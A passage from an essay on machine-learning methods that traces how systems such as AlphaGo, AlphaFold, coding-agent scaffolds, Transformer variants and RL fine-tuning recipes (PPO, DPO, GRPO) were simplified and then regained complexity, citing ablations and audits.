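| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, hand-designed features, rollouts, separate networks | A deeper network, search during training | Beat the version that played Lee 100–0 |
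| AlphaZero (2017) | Use of the board's symmetry, settings specific to Go | Chess and shogi | Beat a three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules of the game during search | A learned model of the game | Slightly stronger than AlphaZero |

Rollouts made AlphaGo stronger in 2016. DeepMind tested it with the value network alone, with rollouts alone, and with both combined, and the combined version won at least 95% of its games against either of the others. AlphaGo Zero could do without rollouts because its value estimates were much better.

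Keeping the policy and value networks separate seems to have made the program weaker. DeepMind trained several designs on the same fixed collection of games, and merging the two networks added about 600 Elo points, a lead that corresponds to winning about 97% of games. This is the clearest evidence of harm in this line of systems, because the training data stayed the same.

The evidence about human games is less clear. A network trained to imitate human players was stronger than the self-play network at first, but the self-play network overtook it within a day. The imitation network remained better at predicting human moves. DeepMind's AlphaGo Master used AlphaGo Zero's learning method but started from human games and kept the hand-designed features and rollouts. It lost 89–11 to a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. Perhaps starting from human games gave Master habits that further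 training didn't remove. But DeepMind gave few details of Master's training, so AlphaGo Zero may also have won because it trained for longer.

DeepMind used much more compute as it removed these parts. The networks in the first published AlphaGo took about a month to train on 50 graphics chips, or about four years on one chip. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. At 0.4 seconds a move and roughly 200 moves a game, that would take one machine about 12 years, so DeepMind must have had around 1,500 machines playing at once. AlphaZero's self-play for Go used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips for 34 hours, or about 19 years on one chip, and each of those chips was much faster than the graphics chips of 2016.

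Later work with less compute suggests that Go knowledge remained useful. In 2019 David Wu published KataGo, which improved AlphaZero's method and put some of this knowledge back. It overtook a leading open-source copy of AlphaZero after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics chips. In Wu's ablations, training without the Go-specific inputs took about 1.55 times as much compute to reach the same strength, a difference that matters more to someone with 30 chips than to a laboratory with thousands.

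DeepMind removed parts from AlphaZero so that one program could play Go, chess and shogi. AlphaGo Zero had treated each Go position as eight equivalent ones by rotating and reflecting the board. AlphaZero made no use of these symmetries, according to *Learning to Play*, because chess and shogi don't have them. They are exact in Go, so ignoring them is very unlikely to have made the program stronger at that game. The 60–40 result is also weaker evidence than it looks, since two equal programs would produce a score at least that lopsided about 6% of the time. AlphaZero did very well at chess and shogi, and in chess it beat the leading program, Stockfish, while examining 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

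MuZero is harder to classify because it has less hand-built knowledge than AlphaZero but more parts. AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the board position after each move. MuZero learned to predict the consequences of a move, which required an additional trained component. It slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go with less computation per position, and DeepMind could also apply it to Atari games, where AlphaZero's search would have needed a perfect simulator. DeepMind used 1,000 chips of a newer type to generate self-play games for each board game MuZero learned.

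AlphaGo Zero used no games or parameters from AlphaGo, so the simpler system didn't need data from the more complex one. But its development may well have depended on the confidence DeepMind gained from AlphaGo. By 2017 DeepMind knew that a neural network combined with search could beat a champion, which made it much easier to justify using 1,500 machines for a program that begins by playing at random. We can't tell whether anyone would have tried this without AlphaGo.

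### Protein structure: from AlphaFold 2 to SimpleFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Predicting the shape from the chain was a famous problem in biology for about fifty years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to solving it for single proteins in 2020, when it won CASP14, a competition to predict structures the organisers hadn't yet released.

AlphaFold 2 used many ideas specific to proteins. It searched databases for related proteins and lined up their sequences, since two positions that change together over evolution are probably touching. It kept a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and revised the entry for each pair (i, j) using the entries for (i, k) and (j, k), because the distances between three amino acids have to form a possible triangle. These "triangle updates" take a lot of computation, since a chain of 500 amino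 acids has 250,000 ordered pairs but 125 million ordered triples. In DeepMind's ablations, many of the parts contributed to the accuracy, and no single one accounted for it.

AlphaFold 3, from 2024, dropped some of this machinery but kept the table of pairs and the triangle updates. It does much less processing of related sequences. AlphaFold 2 placed each amino acid as a rigid piece and then set the angles of its side chain, but AlphaFold 3 starts from random atom positions and gradually removes the noise. This method works for any kind of molecule, so AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins bind to drugs and DNA. On a benchmark of 428 drug-like molecules bound to proteins, it placed about 76% correctly, against about 52% for a standard docking program that is given the protein's real structure. For single proteins, it was only a little better than AlphaFold 2.

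The new output stage also tended to produce neat structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. DeepMind corrected this by adding predictions from a version of AlphaFold 2 to the training data. Those predictions show these regions as long loose loops. The simpler output stage therefore relied on data from the complex one it replaced.

Apple's SimpleFold relies on such data far more. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, removed the related sequences, the table of pairs and the triangle updates, and built the predictor from ordinary Transformer blocks. To make a training example, they mix the true atom positions x with random noise ε:

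x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the true structure. To fold a new protein, the program starts with random atom positions (t = 0) and moves the atoms in small steps along the predicted direction until t = 1. AlphaFold 2's geometric modules gave the same answer however the protein was turned, whereas SimpleFold has to learn this from randomly rotated examples.

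These are average TM-scores, which measure how well the overall shape matches on a scale from 0 to 1. CASP14 is the harder of the two benchmarks. ESMFold is a system from Meta that replaced related sequences with a language model trained on proteins:

| System | Related sequences | Pairs and triangles | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
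| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | No | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |

ESMFold is the more informative comparison for the triangle updates, because SimpleFold uses the same family of protein language model. The largest SimpleFold is slightly behind ESMFold on one benchmark and slightly ahead on the other, so a big enough Transformer seems able to replace the triangle updates. On CASP14, SimpleFold passed ESMFold only at 1.6 billion parameters. SimpleFold trails AlphaFold 2 by much more on CASP14. ESMFold has a similar gap, so the missing sequences probably explain much of it.

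Part of the gap may also come from training SimpleFold to generate structures from noise. When other researchers retrained AlphaFold 2 to do this, its CASP14 score fell from 0.845 to 0.740. A benchmark with one correct answer per protein favours a program that always gives its single best guess. SimpleFold did better than the retrained AlphaFold 2 on proteins that change shape when another molecule binds to them, scoring 0.893 against 0.864. But when both systems had extra training on simulations of moving proteins, the retrained AlphaFold 2 was ahead on ten of 13 measures.

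The largest SimpleFold model was trained on about 9 million structures, of which only about 160,000 came from experiments. The other 98% were predictions, mostly by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, and ESMFold's training set had itself included about 12 million AlphaFold 2 predictions. Wang and colleagues kept only predictions with high confidence scores, which came from the same programs that made the predictions.

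SimpleFold would not necessarily fail without the predicted structures. Wang and colleagues trained a 700-million-parameter model on the experimental structures alone, then on three larger collections that added more and more predictions. Accuracy tended to rise with the amount of data. They didn't repeat the experiment with the largest model, which presumably has the most to gain from extra examples. AlphaFold 2 had also learned partly from its own predictions, though on a much smaller scale.

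SimpleFold is also less simple than its name suggests. It uses a protein language model with 3 billion parameters, whose training isn't counted as part of the method. It adds a loss for the distances between nearby atoms, and it uses a rule-based chemistry program to supply a typical shape for each amino acid.

The work on protein structure is the best support for the idea that a complex system makes a simple one possible. It gives almost no evidence that the complex parts had become harmful, because AlphaFold 2 remained well ahead on the hardest test of single structures. If a team had tried SimpleFold's recipe in 2018, it would have had no large collection of accurate predictions to learn from, and it would probably have concluded that the model needed more built-in biology.

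### Coding agents: from SWE-agent to a hundred lines

SWE-bench is a benchmark of problems that people reported in open-source Python projects. A program gets the report and the code, and it succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests. Researchers often use a smaller set, either SWE-bench Lite, with 300 problems, or SWE-bench Verified, with 500 that human reviewers checked.

In 2024 a group at Princeton released SWE-agent, a scaffold for this kind of work. The group thought that models, like people, need a suitable interface, so it gave them a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time, special search commands, and an editor that rejected changes with syntax errors. These extra parts helped GPT-4 Turbo, which solved 18% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite with them and 11% with an ordinary command line.

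*Agentless* (2024) instead stopped letting the model choose what to do next. It follows a fixed sequence of finding the faulty code, writing possible repairs and testing them. It solved 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, or 32%, at about $0.70 per problem, the best result among open-source systems. SWE-agent had solved about 18% with the same model, GPT-4o. OpenAI then used Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

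Agentless is simpler for the model, but its designers had to decide every stage in advance. mini-SWE-agent, which the SWE-agent group released in 2025, has neither preset stages nor SWE-agent's special tools. The model writes a command, the computer runs it, the output goes back to the model, and the loop repeats. The agent itself takes about 100 lines of Python. With Claude Sonnet 4, it solved 65% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic had reported about 70% for the same model with its own unpublished scaffold, a difference of about 25 problems. With Gemini 3 Pro, mini-SWE-agent solved more than 74%, according to *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, the project's description of a later version.

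| Scaffold | Removed | Added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (2024) | – | Special viewer, search and editor | 18% of Lite (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Agentless (2024) | The model's choice of what to do next | A fixed sequence of stages | 32% of Lite (GPT-4o) |
| mini-SWE-agent (2025) | Special tools and fixed stages | – | 65% of Verified (Sonnet 4) |

The percentages in this table don't show which scaffold is best, because the models and problem sets differ. Comparisons that hold the model fixed are more useful. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved over a third fewer problems with a plain command line than with a specialized interface. In 2025, Sonnet 4 solved only about a fourteenth fewer, even compared with a scaffold built by the model's own developer. The specialized interface had become largely unnecessary, probably because developers had begun training models specifically for this kind of work,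 whereas earlier models had mostly learned to chat.

Earlier agents may also have helped to produce the better models. In 2025 the Princeton group trained a smaller open model on about 5,000 successful runs of SWE-agent with a strong model. The smaller model solved about 40% of SWE-bench Verified. So a scaffold can supply training data for models that later need less scaffolding, much as AlphaFold 2 did for SimpleFold. Commercial laboratories don't publish enough about their training data to show how much this contributed to models such as Sonnet 4.

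By late 2026, SWE-bench's maintainers were using the minimal scaffold to compare language models on equal terms, and they deliberately avoided tuning it for higher scores. They warn that results from its first and second versions aren't necessarily comparable, because the second changed how the model issues commands. *mini-swe-agent* also reports that the scaffold beats Claude Code and Codex, the commercial agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, on a newer benchmark, DeepSWE.

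That might mean the commercial agents' extra machinery has become harmful, but there are other possible explanations. Claude Code and Codex have to work with people on all kinds of tasks, and some of their machinery is there to ask permission or prevent accidents, which doesn't raise benchmark scores. Hand-written scaffolds with little code can also compete with elaborate ones on other tasks. On AIME problems, for example, a majority vote beat automatically evolved scaffolds.

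### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The program around the model still mattered in November 2026, even though better models had made some scaffolds unnecessary. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. The gap was larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% and 49.8%.

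ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and scores well by needing few actions. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two setups for an earlier version of Astra at several levels of reasoning effort:

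| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model did better in the adapted setup with no extra reasoning than in the standard setup with the maximum amount. The adapted runs also cost less, about $17,000 compared with $26,000. Without the reasoning behind its last move, a model presumably has to work much of it out again.

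The setup can also change which model comes first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But in the table on ARC Prize's *Results* page, which seems to give each model's better score, GPT-6.2 is first with 100% and Fable 5.2 has 97.7%. Comparing models with a minimal scaffold is fair in that every model gets the same one, but the scaffold may suit some models better than others, as the batch size did in the metric-learning audit.

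The adapted setup is still quite simple, with just two general settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that they raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from about 13% to 38.3% on the benchmark's public games. The Decoder reported that François Chollet, who created the benchmark, considered such settings fair as long as they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and were available to every customer.

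A much more elaborate scaffold raised the same model's score far higher. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Schema, in which the model writes a program that describes how the game works, tests it against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way. The score is slightly inflated because Schema replayed any game with a score below 80, using a higher level of effort, and kept the better result, but that can't account for most of the rise from 38% to 95%.

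GPT-6 Astra, released soon afterwards, reached 99.9% with just the two general settings, though on a different set of games. ARC Prize observed that it tracked each game's rules and its planned moves in its own compact notation, which is roughly the work that Schema had organised from outside the model. So Schema's machinery, like SWE-agent's special editor, was useful for one generation of models and mostly unnecessary for the next. Preserving the model's reasoning, however, still raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points. Scaffolding that supplies missing skills becomes less useful as models improve, but even a better model can't always reconstruct information that it would lose without a scaffold.

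Complex methods also stayed useful to people who couldn't run the largest models. The ARC Prize competitions allow only limited hardware and no internet access, so entrants can't wait for more compute to make complex methods unnecessary. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard with one graphics chip and nine hours. It combined an open model with files for confirmed and rejected rules, several methods of shrinking the model to fit the chip, and extra training on recorded runs. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

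## How complexity returns after a simplification

When a simple method succeeds, many people try to improve it, and the easiest change is to add a part. This happened with both the Transformer and reinforcement learning for language models. They are good cases because researchers later tested many of the additions side by side.

### The Transformer and its modifications

By 2017 the best translation systems were mostly recurrent networks such as LSTMs, with an extra mechanism called attention that let the network look back at any word of the source sentence. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google kept the attention and removed the recurrence. In their design, each token produces three lists of numbers, a query q, a key k and a value v. To update a token, the network compares its query with the key of every token j, and gives token j the weight

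exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

where d is the length of the lists. It then adds up the values with these weights, and a small two-layer network processes the result for each token separately. No calculation has to wait for the previous word, so a graphics chip can handle a whole training sentence at once. After three and a half days on eight chips, the Transformer beat the best earlier English-German results by more than 2 BLEU points.

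Researchers proposed a great many changes to this design over the next three years, but the most widely used models adopted few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tried to find out why. They put dozens of the changes into one codebase, trained every version on the same text with nearly always the same settings, and then fine-tuned each one on other tasks. These are some of their results, with SuperGLUE as a test of language understanding:

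| Version | Parameters | Training steps per second | Final loss | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 million | 3.50 | 1.838 | 71.7 |
| SwiGLU | 223 million | 3.53 | 1.789 | 76.0 |
| RMSNorm | 223 million | 3.68 | 1.821 | 75.5 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232 million | 2.24 | 1.821 | 76.8 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 million | 3.18 | 1.758 | 75.4 |
| Evolved Transformer | 217 million | 3.09 | 1.863 | 73.7 |
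| Dynamic convolution | 257 million | 2.65 | 2.047 | 58.3 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 million | 0.88 | 2.053 | 70.1 |

Most of the changes to the Transformer didn't help, and the ones that did were often tiny. SwiGLU changes the formula inside the small two-layer network so that it multiplies two transformed copies of its input, and RMSNorm rescales numbers between layers with a shorter formula. Other changes improved results but added parameters or slowed training. The Evolved Transformer, found by an automated search over designs, had a slightly worse loss than the baseline.

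The inventors of another group of successful changes had developed them in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues were using, and may have unknowingly fitted them to its quirks. Narang and colleagues also considered whether they had programmed the other changes wrongly. They wrote to the creators of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was right.

Poor settings are harder to rule out. Narang and colleagues tried 25 other configurations of the Universal Transformer, and only two beat their first attempt. The best lowered the loss early in training from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182. But these results cover only one of dozens of techniques.

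Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer modifications on models of 1.2 billion parameters. Across three runs of the baseline, the average score on 12 benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found two modifications that were clearly better than the baseline, by 0.9 and 0.7 points, and five that were clearly worse. The other 12 could not be clearly distinguished from the baseline. At 3 billion parameters, one of the two better modifications failed to train with any of three seeds.

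The results support small changes a little more than the title suggests. Zhao and colleagues retrained seven of the modifications that had scored above the baseline, this time at 3 billion parameters, and all seven scored above it again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They compared all seven with a single baseline run, so an unusually low score on that run would have made every modification look better. But if the noise is similar to that at the smaller size, only a very unlucky run would explain gains this large. The best of the seven combined two changes, neither of which had clearly beaten the baseline on its own.

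They also found that loss could be a poor guide to benchmark performance. One modification changed the formula for the attention weights so that they no longer had to add up to 1. The loss rose by only 2.4%, but the benchmark average fell by 16 points. Someone comparing only losses might have thought the change nearly worked and kept developing it.

Every modification had to use the baseline's training settings, so methods that need different ones were at a disadvantage. HyperConnections, one of the clear failures, was also tested without a part of its original design, which the shared code didn't support. Its inventors report benefits in much larger models, and this experiment can't rule those out.

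### What lasted from 2017 to 2026

The baseline that Zhao and colleagues used is the standard design behind open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Comparing it with the 2017 Transformer gives a fair list of the changes that lasted:

| Part | 2017 | Standard open-weight design in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall layout | An encoder reads, a decoder writes | Decoder only |
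| Word order | Wave patterns added to the input | Rotation of queries and keys (RoPE) |
| Rescaling | LayerNorm, after each block | RMSNorm, before each block |
| Two-layer network | ReLU | SwiGLU |
| Attention | Each query head has its own keys and values | Groups of query heads share them |

These are mostly one-for-one replacements, and some of them are simplifications. Dropping the encoder removed about half of the design. In the 1.2-billion-parameter baseline, 32 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, which cuts the memory needed to store them for a long text to a quarter. Nobody had a good theory of why some of the others worked. Noam Shazeer, who proposed SwiGLU in 2020, wrote that he had no explanation for its success and attributed it to divine benevolence.

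The big exception is the mixture of experts, which many of the largest models use. It replaces the two-layer network with many alternatives, and needs a router to choose among them for each token and some way to stop the router from overusing a few of them. This adds complexity but can also improve performance. In the 2021 comparison, the Switch Transformer, an early version of the idea, had the lowest loss of any design, with about the same computation per token as the baseline.

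The architecture became only moderately more complicated in nine years of intense work. Thousands of people proposed additions, most of which failed to spread. Most of the new complexity arose in data preparation, in the low-level code that runs the chips, and above all in training after pretraining.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public race called the NanoGPT speedrun gives an unusually precise record of how much additions help. In May 2024, Karpathy's code took 45 minutes on eight H100 chips to train a 124-million-parameter language model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28. Anyone can submit a version that reaches that loss faster. Keller Jordan, who runs the race, requires enough repeated runs to show that the result is unlikely to be luck.

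| Date | Record | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Starting point |
| January to July 2025 | About 3 min | Muon, RoPE, a squared ReLU, QK-norm, extra connections between layers, a low-precision output layer, and more |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 min 20 s | Many small changes not published elsewhere |
| March 2026 | 1 min 26 s | New kinds of attention and embedding, faster low-level code |
| June 2026 | 1 min 17 s | Changes found with an AI system |

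METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records up to March 2026. The first 20, up to January 2025, cut the time from 45 minutes to about 3, or roughly 13% per record. The next 57 cut it from 3 minutes to 1.43, or about 1.3% per record. The later contributors were just as clever, and arguably more so, since a third of their records introduced a new idea, while only one of the first 20 did (Muon). But ideas borrowed directly from papers and software libraries account for a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas for 3-fold and new ones for 1.6-fold, which multiply to give the total of about 31. The classification is rough, since one person did it with the help of an AI model.

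The program gained parts as it got faster, and at some point people lost track of how the parts worked together. While trying to improve the record, an AI agent called Station discovered that the setting for the width of the attention window had no effect in the compiled program. Contributors had missed the bug for months.

The race is only useful as evidence about language models in general if its gains carry over to larger ones. Some clearly do. Developers used Muon to train Kimi K2 and also GLM-4.5, which is thousands of times the size of the speedrun's model. In 2024 Jordan reported that a model of 1.5 billion parameters matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark after 10 hours of training with Muon, compared with 13.3 hours with AdamW. QK-norm, which rescales queries and keys before comparing them, and the squared ReLU beat the baseline at both model sizes in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.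 Neither began in the speedrun, however, so these two results are better evidence that the contributors chose borrowed ideas well than that their own inventions carry over.

Karpathy's nanochat project is another check. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying in January 2026 that he could match the 2019 GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests for about $73, down from about $43,000, and that many of the latest improvements had come from the speedrun. These figures don't separate the speedrun's contribution from that of better chips and data. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports estimates, made with AI models, that the speedrun's savings in calculation track its savings in time fairly closely. This is mildly encouraging, because a trick that saves time only by keeping a particular chip busier is less likely to be useful elsewhere.

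There is little evidence on whether the hundreds of small adjustments help large models. METR points out that tricks that help only at small scale probably won't transfer, and that the list of records omits failed attempts. It seems reasonable to expect that only a few of the speedrun's parts will matter for large models.

### From PPO to GRPO

Reinforcement learning for language models has a shorter history but has changed direction more often. To train the original ChatGPT, people compared pairs of answers, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and an algorithm called PPO trained the language model to earn high rewards. PPO began in 2017 as a simplification of an earlier method, TRPO. For language models, though, it needed four large networks at once: the model being trained, a frozen copy to keep it from changing too much, the reward model, and a value network that predicted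 the reward from an unfinished answer.

The gap between the actual and predicted reward is the advantage, A. For each token, PPO takes the ratio ρ of the token's new probability to its old one, and maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A)

where clip limits ρ to the given range. The model therefore gains nothing by making a good token more than 20% likelier in one round of updates.

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimization, or DPO, which dropped two of the four networks. It relies on a piece of algebra. If training balances the reward r against drift from the frozen copy, the ideal model gives answer y to prompt x a probability π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x)·e^(r/β), where π_ref is the frozen copy and β sets the penalty for drift. Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When you compare two answers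 to the same prompt, that term cancels. The language model's own probabilities can then do the job of the reward model, and training minimises

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here y_w is the answer people preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start of training the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, the expression in brackets becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47.

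DPO is about as easy to run as ordinary fine-tuning, and it spread quickly. But it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, not on new responses the model generates during training. In 2024 Shusheng Xu and colleagues found that a carefully tuned PPO did better than DPO on dialogue and programming tasks.

Arash Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere simplified in a different way that year, by returning to REINFORCE, a rule from 1992 that makes an answer more likely in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. For the baseline they used the average reward of the model's other answers to the same prompt, which made the value network unnecessary. In their tests this method did better than PPO and DPO. They argued that PPO's safeguards suit networks trained from scratch, whereas a pretrained model already gives sensible answers.

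GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for its R1 model in January 2025, is close to this. The model answers each question several times, and the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four answers to a mathematics problem earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, where 1 means correct. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes every token of the two correct answers likelier and every token of the wrong ones less likely. (Software that divides by n − 1 when it calculates the standard deviation gives 0.87 instead of 1.)

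| Method | Networks during training | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (2022 recipe) | Model, frozen copy, reward model, value network | People's choices, through the reward model |
| DPO | Model, frozen copy | People's choices, directly |
| REINFORCE variant | Model, frozen copy, reward model | People's choices, through the reward model |
| GRPO in R1 (mathematics) | Model, frozen copy | A program that checks the answer |

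DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, its experimental version, using only GRPO and automatic checking, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But R1-Zero also mixed languages and wrote reasoning that was hard to read. DeepSeek used four stages of training for the R1 model it released to the public, so some of the complexity returned within the same project.

### Repairs to GRPO

After GRPO became widely used, people found faults in it. If every sampled answer to a question is right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Clipping also restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, so the model may settle on one way of solving problems before it has explored others.

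DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University in March 2025, addressed both. It raised the upper limit of the clip to 1.28, and it replaced questions that every answer got right or every answer got wrong. It also changed how tokens count towards the loss and penalised answers that ran too long. The team reported its gains on the 2024 AIME one step at a time:

| Recipe, with each change added to the last | Score |
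|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| Leave out answers cut off by the length limit | 36 |
| Higher clip limit | 38 |
| Penalty for long answers | 41 |
| Count every token equally | 42 |
| Replace questions with no signal | 50 |

This is the add-one-in pattern, so the credit each part gets may depend on the order. And the AIME has 30 questions.

More repairs followed. Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it gives too much weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Alibaba's GSPO computes one ratio for a whole answer instead of one per token. MiniMax's CISPO caps a token's weight but never removes it from the update entirely, as PPO's clip can. Repairs continued into 2026, and *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a May 2026 paper on diagnosing and mitigating "advantage collapse"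 in GRPO.

### Which gains survived an audit

By April 2025, the developers of many small models claimed that some version of this training had improved their models' reasoning. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models built on DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had learned from R1's answers, only DeepScaleR showed clear gains across the benchmarks. Two others improved on the 2024 AIME, but their gains on the 2025 AIME were much less convincing.

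One of those two, FastCuRL, is a good test of added complexity. DeepScaleR trained in three stages, with a longer limit on answers in each. FastCuRL used five, alternating between shortening and lengthening the model's reasoning. Averaged over the audit's six benchmarks, FastCuRL scored 52.9% and DeepScaleR 53.0%, so the two additional stages made no visible difference to the final model. They may have saved compute, since the FastCuRL paper reports needing only half as many training steps, but the audit didn't test this.

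Reinforcement learning improved models much more when they hadn't already learned from a stronger model. On a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, one method raised a 7-billion-parameter base model's score from 64.3% to 79.4%, a gain about 50 times the spread between random seeds, but its developers' own fine-tuned version scored 82.9%. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that running the same model on a different computing cluster could change its 2024 AIME score by up to 8 points, more than the gain many papers claimed for a new algorithm.

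### A test with 400,000 hours of computing

Small noisy tests can't settle which parts matter in a large training run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on the question, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. They measured the share of held-out problems that the model solved, and fitted this curve to each run:

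R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the score after compute C, and R₀ is the score at the start. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, not the advantage. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B describes how steeply the score climbs. The curve distinguishes changes that raise the ceiling from changes that get the model to the same ceiling with less compute, which a single score can't do.

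Only a few choices raised the ceiling much. The largest gain, from 0.52 to 0.61, came from doing the last layer's calculation at higher precision, both when generating answers and when training on them. Developers usually use a different program for each step, and the two programs round numbers slightly differently, so they compute different probabilities for the same token. Replacing DAPO's loss with GSPO or CISPO also raised the ceiling by a large margin. The three ways of normalising advantages, which had been the subject of several papers, all performed about the same.

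Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into ScaleRL, a recipe of around eight components. They then removed the components one at a time, using 16,000 chip-hours for each run. The ceiling hardly changed in most cases. Even the precision fix, which had raised the ceiling by 0.09 when added to the basic recipe, made little difference when removed from the full one. Presumably other components, such as the more robust loss, were compensating for the same rounding errors.

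Most of the remaining differences were in speed. Going back to DAPO's loss lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. If C_mid stays the same, reaching 90% of the possible gain would then take about 3.5 times C_mid instead of 3.0, or 16% more compute. Saving that compute is worthwhile in a run that costs millions of dollars, but matters little for a small model trained over a weekend.

Khatri and colleagues argue for keeping components that look redundant, because they may prevent trouble in other settings. That argument alone would justify keeping almost anything, but they tested it for the precision fix, which helped again when they trained a much larger mixture-of-experts model. They also checked their curves by predicting the second half of a 100,000-hour run from the first half, and the prediction was close.

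### Stripping the recipe down again

In late 2025, He, Qu and colleagues asked in *JustRL* whether small models needed the accumulated techniques at all. They listed nine techniques that developers had used to train such models, including multiple training stages, changing settings during training and length penalties. Most earlier models used three to seven of them. JustRL used one, the higher clip limit from DAPO, and trained in a single stage with fixed settings.

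| Starting model | Before | JustRL | More complex rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled model, 1.5 billion | 37.7 | 54.9 | 53.1 (ProRL-V2, nine stages) |
| OpenMath-Nemotron, 1.5 billion | 56.7 | 64.3 | 63.8 (QuestA, staged hints) |

The scores are averages over nine mathematics benchmarks. He et al. also report using half as much compute as the rivals, but they assume that the rivals threw away half of the answers they generated. Without that assumption, the rivals used about the same amount of compute.

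JustRL's leads of 1.8 and 0.5 points are not solid evidence that it is better, because He and colleagues trained each model only once. Khatri and colleagues found that the ceiling varied by about 2 points either way between identical runs of a different recipe, and such variation could easily produce both leads. But the argument for the simpler recipe only needs a tie. If one stage with fixed settings does as well as nine stages, anyone who wants the other eight has to show that they help.

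He and colleagues then put two of the techniques back. With DAPO's penalty for long answers, the score on the 2024 AIME levelled off at 50% instead of 55%, although the same penalty had appeared to add 3 points in DAPO's own table. With both the penalty and a more lenient answer checker, the score levelled off at 45%. With the penalty, the model's word choices became much less varied early in training, and He and colleagues suspect that it stopped exploring too soon. These results also come from single runs, though the gaps are larger.

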